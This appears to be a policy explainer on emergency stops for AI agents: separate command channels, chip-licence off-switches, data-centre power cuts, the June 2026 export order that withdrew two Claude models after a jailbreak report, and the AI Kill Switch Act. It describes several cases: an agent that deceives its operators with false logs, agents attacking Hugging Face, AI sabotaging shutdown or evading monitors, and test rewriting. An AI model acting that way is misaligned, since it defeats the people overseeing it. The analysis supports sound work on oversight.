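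Google had prepared a "red button" that could turn the new check off. Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was finished within 40. In one large region, so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded a database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The engineers responded quickly and already had an off-control, but the broker's agents would have sent 96,000 requests in 40 minutes.

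The outage also disabled the page where Google announces outages, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud. Ventrata reported that its systems still worked, although its checkout and payments had problems. An outage like this would be dangerous during an attempt to stop agents, because the agents' programs might keep running while the commands to manage them failed.

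Some of Google's planned repairs could make a fast stop harder. Google plans to spread such records gradually so that it has time to catch mistakes, but an order to suspend a dangerous customer has to arrive everywhere at once. It also plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through when a check breaks. If a suspension relied on that check, the customer's agents would regain access whenever it failed.

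During routine maintenance at Facebook, a command that should only have measured the capacity of the company's backbone, the private network between its data centres, disconnected all of it. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's smaller sites, which connect the backbone to the internet, were set to stop advertising their name servers if they could not reach the data centres. This rule makes sense when one site has a bad connection, but every site lost contact at once, so all the name servers became unreachable.

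Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the usual network. The out-of-band network, a second connection for managing equipment when the first fails, was down as well. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages also stopped working without the name servers. The company sent engineers to the sites, where security measures slowed them down.

Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees lost their email and that their door badges stopped working. Facebook mentions neither in its report and attributes the delay on site to strict access procedures and to equipment designed to be hard to modify. The company had practised for the loss of a whole region, but never for the loss of its entire backbone.

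### A separate command channel

Both outages are good arguments for sending stop orders through a separate command channel that does not depend on the systems it may have to stop. The channel needs its own network connection, sign-in and way of finding machines. Facebook's out-of-band network showed that a second connection alone isn't enough.

Engineers can estimate how much a shared weakness matters. If p is the chance that either channel is down, and β is the share of each channel's failures that come from a common cause, the chance that both are down is roughly

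βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If each channel is down 1 percent of the time and their failures have no common causes, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time. If half the failures have a common cause, such as a name server that both channels use, that figure rises to about 0.5 percent, fifty times as high. The agents can also cause both channels to fail by taking over a server that both rely on.

For the broker, a separate channel could be as simple as an emergency contact at each supplier who answers at night and a list of account numbers stored outside both clouds. A cloud company needs much more, including staff who can get into its buildings when the network is down.

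A channel that can stop everything is also an attractive target for attackers. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly of IBM's cloud division, told Communications of the ACM that, if Facebook's account was accurate, a hacker inside the network could have taken all of it down with one router command. Requiring a second signature on any worldwide order would reduce that risk.

The owner of the channel also has to decide what agents should do when messages stop arriving, just as a service has to decide what to do when it cannot check a token. If agents halt unless they receive fresh permission every few minutes, they will stop even if the channel breaks. But a single fault can then halt every agent, just as one fault took all of Facebook's name servers offline under a similar rule. The broker can accept that risk because its staff can book slots by hand for a day, but a cloud company could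 not safely impose the rule on all its customers.

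## Stops in chips and in the electricity supply

Under a chip operating licence, the chips that run AI agents would work only while they held a recent, signed authorisation, so the issuer could stop them by not renewing it. Nobody has yet built such a system for AI chips. Cutting a data centre's electricity needs no new technology, but US law offers no quick way to order it.

### How a chip licence would work

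The proposal goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. A security module on each data-centre AI chip would check for a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically, and would block the chip if the key was missing or out of date. The main aim was to counter smuggling, since a chip that reached a forbidden buyer would stop working when its licence ran out.

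Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single module with thousands of small "security blocks" spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. A block gets its licence in five steps:

1. It generates a random number that it will use only once, and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
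2. If the authoriser agrees, it signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. The public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block halts the operation it controls.

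The owner can't reuse an old licence, because the number is different each time. Petrie designed the chip to stop when no new licence arrives, because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

The allowance counts operations, so a "24-hour licence" covers the amount of work a chip does in a day at full capacity. A chip running at a quarter of its capacity could use it for four days. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so after an ordinary power cut a data centre would have to wait for new licences before resuming work.

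Withholding a licence stops every program on the chip. Petrie suggests that later versions could license only particular models or approved workloads. Without that, a regulator that wanted to stop one customer's agents in a shared data centre would also have to stop other customers' programs, much as a cloud company does when it closes a region.

### What exists and what is only proposed

Current chips already contain some of the parts that a hardware stop would need. CNAS gives the example of the iPhone, whose chips prevent users from installing unauthorised applications. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, checks that its firmware (the basic software that controls the chip) carries a valid signature. The nearest commercial parallel is Intel On Demand, which uses licences to switch on features of a processor. However,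 NVIDIA designed the H100's protections for customers who share a cloud, and these protections do not secure the chip against someone with physical possession of it.

Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Off-switches embedded in chips are in the second-lowest category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Shared control by several key holders is in the lowest category, "speculative". A cloud company's power to suspend a customer is in the highest category because companies already use it.

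CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take another four years to become widespread. On these estimates, even if the firms had started in January 2024, the chips would not become widespread until sometime between mid-2029 and early 2032. CNAS suggests adding an early form of licence to exported chips through a firmware update, which would be faster but easier to defeat.

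The new circuits might also take up more room than Petrie expects. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would occupy about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 transistors a tight limit for a block that includes defences against physical attack.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA writes that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, the company was responding to China's internet regulator, which had accused it of building them in. NVIDIA points out that its processors also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. CNAS would apply licences mainly to data-centre AI chips, which partly answers this objection, but a hospital may also depend on software in a data centre.

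The US Congress has so far concentrated on locating chips. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026), the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, but would not allow anyone to disable them. By December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Infobae adds that Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, plans a stricter bill for 2027. Operators of advanced processors would need a licence, and each processor would have to verify that licence before connecting. This would be close to what CNAS proposed.

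### The signing keys are the stop authority

Under a licence system, the people who hold the signing keys decide at every renewal whether the chips will run. A law may entitle someone else to order a stop, but the chips will stop only if the key holders refuse to sign. They also decide when the chips may restart. Petrie recommends a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to issue a licence, so that a thief with one key cannot keep the chips running.

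Suppose licences last 24 hours and need signatures from three of five key holders, each of whom is available 90 percent of the time. Renewal fails if none, one or two of them are available. If their absences are independent, the probability is

0.1⁵ + (5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴) + (10 × 0.9² × 0.1³) = 0.00856, or 0.86 percent.

With one renewal a day, that makes about three unintended halts a year, each of which would stop every chip that depends on those keys. A deliberate stop could take up to 24 hours, because the chips would first use up the licences they already held. In 24 hours, the freight broker's 400 agents would send the port about 3.5 million requests.

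Changing the number of signatures shifts power between those who want the chips to run and those who want them to stop.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a renewal fails | Unintended halts | Refusals that force a stop | Stolen keys that keep the chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | One in six years | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 3 a year | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 30 a year | 2 | 4 |
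| 5 of 5 | 41% | 149 a year | 1 | 5 |

If two of the five signatures are enough, accidental halts are rare, but two holders can keep the chips running against the wishes of the other three. If all five must sign, any one holder can stop every chip, either deliberately or by accidentally failing to sign on time.

A second attempt at renewal would prevent most accidental stops. If the holders renew every 12 hours and each licence still lasts 24, the chips halt only after two failures in a row, which would happen about once in 19 years. Such halts would be more frequent in practice, since a holder on a long flight may miss both attempts. But the chips would then always have at least 12 hours of permission left, so the average delay before a deliberate stop would rise from 12 hours to 18. Hourly licences would allow a stop within an hour, but about 75 renewals a year would fail if each had only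 one attempt and the holders were no more available than before.

Petrie favours licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs if the network between the chips and the authoriser breaks. Licences that short would make a smuggled chip nearly worthless, but they would expire far too slowly to stop agents that are already doing damage. They would be more useful for keeping hardware off after someone has stopped it by other means, because a chip in Petrie's design needs a new signature to resume work after a power-down.

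*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chip licensing as a "pause button" for governments or international bodies. Each licence would give a chip a budget of computation, so that a developer could not finish a very large training run without asking for more. Such a budget would hardly restrain agents, because they run on models that have already been trained. Any budget large enough for an ordinary commercial service would also be large enough for a harmful fleet of agents of the same size.

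### Who should hold the keys

A manufacturer could run the system with its own staff and respond quickly, but it wants to keep its customers happy and is subject to its home government's orders. A national regulator is more accountable to its own public, but foreign buyers would have good reason to distrust it. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a system that lets the United States, where most of the leading designers are based, disable their hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates of AI treaties often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch them off remotely.

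Ansari also describes a proposal to require approval from all or a majority of a defined group of governments. Nobody has worked out in detail who would choose the members or what would happen if one of them failed to answer. Under Petrie's design, the chips would stop if too few governments answered, so a government could halt other countries' data centres by not replying if enough others also failed to reply.

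The location of the key holders matters as much as their number. If three of the five live in one country, its government can compel them to sign or to refuse, and so controls every chip. Putting each key holder in a different country prevents this. But a government that wanted to stop a dangerous fleet on its own soil would then have to persuade two other governments to refuse as well, and the refusals would also stop the chips in those countries if the same keys covered them.

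Thieves with enough keys could issue themselves unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently. Petrie proposes tamper-resistant storage, separate keys for different batches of chips, and backups in several places. Backups protect the keys against destruction but give thieves more places to steal them from. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question the further risk that a misaligned AI system might gain control of the off-switch and use it to shut down other AI systems.

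### When officials might want to cut the power

In a Brown University study, Colgan and colleagues put cutting the grid supply last in a sequence of six responses, because it is the least precise and most costly. The first five are monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre from inside and disconnecting its network. The researchers consider a "middle-range" case, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and the system's developer cannot shut it down. They leave aside a threat to civilisation, in which officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

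In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs an agent on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the agent or the machines. Over several weeks the agent hacks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

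Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier responses might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, it may be unable to, its systems may be compromised, or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable AI system could cause all four, for example by deceiving the people who would otherwise stop it, so officials cannot assume that such failures would be rare coincidences.

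Even in this scenario, the owner of the shared data centre could switch off the firm's machines and leave the other tenants' machines running. Cutting the grid supply would matter only if the owner refused, could not be reached or had lost control of its systems.

### Why a power cut may not stop the agents

The study gives five reasons why an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. A running agent is harder to locate than a training run because running a model takes much less hardware. The possible sites are therefore smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous. The Chip Security Act might help investigators find buildings that contain advanced chips, but they would still have to learn which building was running the agent.

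Backup power is the most direct obstacle to stopping an agent by cutting off its electricity. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. Batteries typically power the servers for a few minutes while generators start, and the generators run until they are out of fuel. If the shared data centre in the example had fuel for 48 hours and the utility disconnected it at noon on Monday, the agent could keep running until noon on Wednesday, or longer if more fuel was delivered.

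Somebody would also have to switch off the generators, which belong to the data centre's owner. The owner could refuse and keep the whole site running, and if they were willing to help, they could have just switched off the agent's machines. This strongly supports the study's judgement that cutting the grid supply is "at best a weak backstop". Some sites may not use the grid at all. Common Dreams' *Most People Think Data Centers Are Creepy, and They’re Right* mentions off-grid gas plants built only for data centres.

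Even a complete power cut would not stop an agent that had already moved elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. The agent might also use computers outside the United States, where a US order would have no direct force.

### Who can disconnect a data centre

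Several parties could interrupt the supply, but the ones with the clearest right to act are private firms.

| Party | What it controls | Ground for acting today | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Power to each rack, the building's supply and the generators | Control of its own site, its contract with the tenant, or a court order | May refuse or be unreachable |
| Utility | The site's connection to the grid | A court order, since its ordinary reasons for disconnection, such as unpaid bills, do not fit | Backup power |
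| Grid operator | Supply across a wider area | Rules for protecting the grid, which do not deal with dangerous software | Backup power, and harm to neighbours |
| Federal or state officials | No switch of their own | A request to one of the firms, or an application to a court | Delay |

US electricity law does not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). The legislators who wrote it did not imagine that a program in one building could endanger people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly.

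If the firms refuse, officials would have to go to court. They would need to identify the site, show a judge why the danger was serious enough and serve the order on someone able to carry it out. The best recipient would usually be the data centre's owner, who controls the generators as well as the grid connection and can shut off one tenant without cutting power to the others. An order addressed only to the utility would leave the generators running. Heatmap reports that the process could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere.

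Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism is fair when a proposal names an official but leaves responders to find the generators, the building's address and the night-time telephone number during the emergency. It applies less to Perez, who proposes emergency authority to order interruptions at the infrastructure level and a duty to maintain the capacity to stop at each site where someone could halt an agentic system. For a data centre, this duty could mean having a tested procedure for shutting off one tenant's machines, including their backup power, and someone on site at all hours who can perform it.

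## How a US government order took two models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to force two AI models offline in less than five hours, whereas US electricity law gives officials no quick way to disconnect a data centre. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

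The two products share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, which the company released to the public on 9 June, has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems. Officials were worried about what people might do with the models, and no agent had escaped control.

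### From Amazon's warning to the letter

The evidence came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

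Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Both accounts could be true if officials treated the jailbreak as a product fault in the earlier calls. Either way, the models were still running when the 90 minutes ended. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

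Anthropic disagreed with both the spoken demand and the letter, but obeyed only the letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order then travelled quickly because officials knew which company to write to and that company could close its own endpoints. The port, by contrast, would have difficulty tracing the freight broker's agents.

### How an order about some users stopped everyone

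Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use the models, whether abroad or in the United States. Americans could still lawfully have used Fable 5 that night, but to serve only them, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality when a request arrived. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A model provider knows which account a request comes from and who pays for it, and may know the country, but these details don't establish the user's nationality.

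Business accounts are harder to sort because one API key may serve a whole company. Suppose 3 percent of the people who work for American firms are foreign persons under the rules, distributed randomly across firms. A firm with 100 employees has about a 5 percent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of employing none. Anthropic could not safely have left even its American corporate customers connected unless each had first checked its own staff. The test is even harder to apply to agents, because an agent that checks invoices overnight has no nationality and colleagues in three countries may read its output.

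The penalties were another reason to shut the models down completely, because leaving even one foreign user connected might have been a crime, whereas disconnecting American users would only hurt Anthropic's business. The order also took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a way to check users' nationality. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls on the nationality of users.

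Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic knows which account belongs to which organisation, so it could restore access without checking anyone's nationality. If the first letter had exempted organisations by name, or had given Anthropic a few days to sort its customers, many American customers could have kept their access.

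Officials may not have wanted to spare American users. Anthropic says the government had demanded that afternoon that both models be taken down altogether. Export law covers foreign persons and does not obviously allow Commerce to take a product away from Americans. The narrower order had the same result, though this does not prove that anyone planned it. In *The Anthropic episode*, law professor Théodore Christakis also warns against reading the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or other allies.

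### Customers and their agents

Anthropic's other models stayed online, and agents could have used them as fallbacks, but any that could not switch would have halted mid-task. Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption but did not say in either of its statements how many agents were interrupted or what state they left their work in. The damage was probably limited, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short a time for many firms to have built anything important on it.

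Users of Mythos 5 had more to lose because they relied on it to find security flaws before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss set back US allies' cyber capabilities. The order also applied to foreign researchers at Anthropic until Lutnick exempted them on 26 June. Rozenshtein had warned that such a control might lock out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

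### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made the government's case in public. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety by refusing to fix it or withdraw the model. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model also had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Unlike fixing the jailbreak, that work was outside Anthropic's control.

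Officials may also have wanted controls before they heard from Amazon. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had damaged trust by giving Mythos access to a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company, according to Fortune (2026).

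On the night of the order, Anthropic objected to the evidence behind it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. It said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic added that no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

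Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. In one, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model that Anthropic tried, including older and weaker ones, produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it.

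Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and chose the outside reader, but others can repeat the tests because the models it names are available. A stronger reply from the government would be that a harmless example does not show everything an attacker could get by the same route. Judging this would require the government's own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done this analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

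By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the government issued an emergency order with no time to comply while the old ones were in place, unless it was concerned about something other than Amazon's jailbreak. As far as is publicly known, the government has not released an evaluation that would settle the matter.

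Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Is using a model an export?

BIS normally controls exports through published rules. To act faster, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately imposes a licence requirement at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to particular parties in China. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered foreign nationals everywhere.

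Lutnick relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement for items that might reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about military intelligence some factual basis, but says that using this concern to justify a worldwide requirement for every foreign person is unprecedented.

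The main legal doubt is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

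Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a rival can train its own model on a large number of the first model's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. Skilled engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the export rules expressly exclude finished programs from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States.

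Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, was more sympathetic and thought the legal framework plausible. He distinguished between controlling a model's weights, controlling its dangerous outputs and controlling all access to it. The law fits weights best, but ordinary users never receive them. Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology, but that would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. The legal argument therefore depends on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak. Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington wanted to switch models on and off, Congress would have to set standards and define a process.

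Other departments had no formal say in the order. Kessler testified that "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. However, in a letter to Lutnick titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Rep. Sam Liccardo and three House colleagues pointed out that the law on emerging technologies has its own requirements for interagency review and public notice, and asked whether Commerce had met them. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so a court may never decide whether it was lawful.

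### Who decided that the models could return

Lutnick both issued the order and judged when it was safe to lift it. In his letter of 26 June, which Axios quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. Mythos 5 came back first although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, presumably because the government could approve each organisation that used it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

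On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The next day, Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on its own services and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as soon as possible. It initially limited Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and continued to consult the government about adding others. This limit may be why S&P Global describes the restriction as only "partially reversed".

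The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and sends them to an older model, so customers sometimes get answers from that model instead.

Anthropic may have had to offer more than a repair. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick also noted the company's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for government research. Liccardo and his colleagues had asked which criteria would decide the models' return, but as far as is publicly known, Commerce has not stated any. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests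 (Bove, 2026), which gives other developers little idea of what they would have to fix.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI agreed and first released the model to about 20 government-approved organisations, which it did not name. After the administration gave its approval, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

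| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's instrument | Letter under export law | Request from White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Customers with access meanwhile | None for two weeks, then listed organisations for Mythos 5 | About 20 organisations |
| Restriction on general use | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |
| Existing work interrupted | Any task that relied on the models | None |

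Delaying a release is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model, because no customer's agents depend on an unreleased model. OpenAI still objected, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps useful tools from the public and from people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, and the source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration since before the order against Anthropic. But after 12 June any developer could see what a refusal might lead to. Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which created this path, had explicitly avoided a licensing regime.

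The review also covered only outside customers, and OpenAI could keep using GPT-5.6 Sol in its own tests. On 11 July, two days after the public release, agents in one of those tests, running on Sol and an unreleased research model, broke into Hugging Face.

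## What laws and bills let governments order

No American statute expressly lets an official order a company to stop a running AI system, so the Commerce Department relied on export law when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would create that power. South Korea and Vietnam already give it to officials. The European Union's AI Act mainly gives officials control over whether a company may sell a system, and leaves the decision to stop a running system to private firms.

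Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the American bill on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before its term ends in early January. Otherwise the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

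### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than 100 million dollars at US cloud prices. A company falls under it if it meets three conditions:

- It runs such a system, or a product that contains one.
- It offers the technology to outsiders through an API or a hosted service.
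- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least 500 million dollars from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

Lawyers could argue over the words "such technology". If the phrase means one model, a company could run a new model for months before the Act applied to it. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, for example, so neither had any revenue in 2025. If the phrase means any AI system above the computing threshold, revenue from the company's older models would count. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, because the newest models are usually the most capable. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle the point when updating the definitions by rule, which the department would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

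A company can qualify without having developed the model itself. For example, a software firm that earned 500 million dollars from a product built on a rented model would qualify. The wholesaler and the freight broker in the earlier examples would not, because they use agents for their own work and do not offer the technology to anyone else.

### What companies would have to be able to stop

Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain the technical means to do four things:

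- stop the system's inference
- end users' access to it
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define what shutting down a system requires beyond stopping its inference. A shutdown could also mean halting training, finding every saved copy or closing the programs through which the model acts. The difference matters because OpenAI needed about ten days in July to find and stop all the versions of the models that had attacked Hugging Face.

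When writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving the people who depend on it to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a stop might disrupt critical infrastructure. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents this graduated response as something the Act would establish, but the bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider it.

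### The triggers

The Secretary could order a stop only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these events would count if it happened outside red-teaming (testing in which people attack a system to find its flaws) or other structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars in economic damage.
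- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining access to its own weights.

Only the trigger for deaths and economic damage requires any harm. The loss-of-control trigger is extremely broad. If a customer asks a coding agent to repair a fault and the agent instead rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. The company would then have to report the incident within 15 days, and the Secretary could issue an order. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a shutdown over one bad repair, but the Secretary would judge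 what was proportionate.

The triggers are also narrow in that they cover what a system does rather than what people do with it. Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problem behind the June order, when officials feared that hackers would misuse Fable 5. However, a user who gets around a model's safeguards has not obviously caused any of the listed incidents. The company would have to be able to suspend that user, but the Secretary could not order the suspension until a covered incident had occurred. Based on the evidence made public in June, the government would probably still have needed export law to act.

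### The order, the petition and the fines

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the order. The company would carry out the order. The government would have no switch of its own and no direct access to a developer's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

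After receiving an order, the company would have to act "as soon as practicable" to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. The bill sets no time limit for the stop itself, so each order would presumably contain one. CISA would then check compliance, for example by inspecting the site or examining operating data, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

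A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If Anthropic had received such an order at 5.21 pm on 12 June, it would have had until the same time on 14 June to file its petition. The Secretary would have had to answer by 19 June at the latest, and silence would have counted as a refusal. Anthropic would also have had until 11 August to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. This process is clearer than the one it had under export law, but the bill would not stop the government from using export law again.

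Only the company that receives the order has these rights. Customers whose agents stop working would have to find another legal route, as Legion LegalTech did when it sued over the June order.

Fines could reach 2 million dollars a day for most violations and 20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The higher fine would ruin a company that earns 500 million dollars a year from the technology, or about 1.4 million a day. A company that earns 50 billion a year, or 137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay than to comply while it contests the order. The department could impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which is too slow to force a stop overnight. In an emergency, the Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue for a court order.

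### Would it have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

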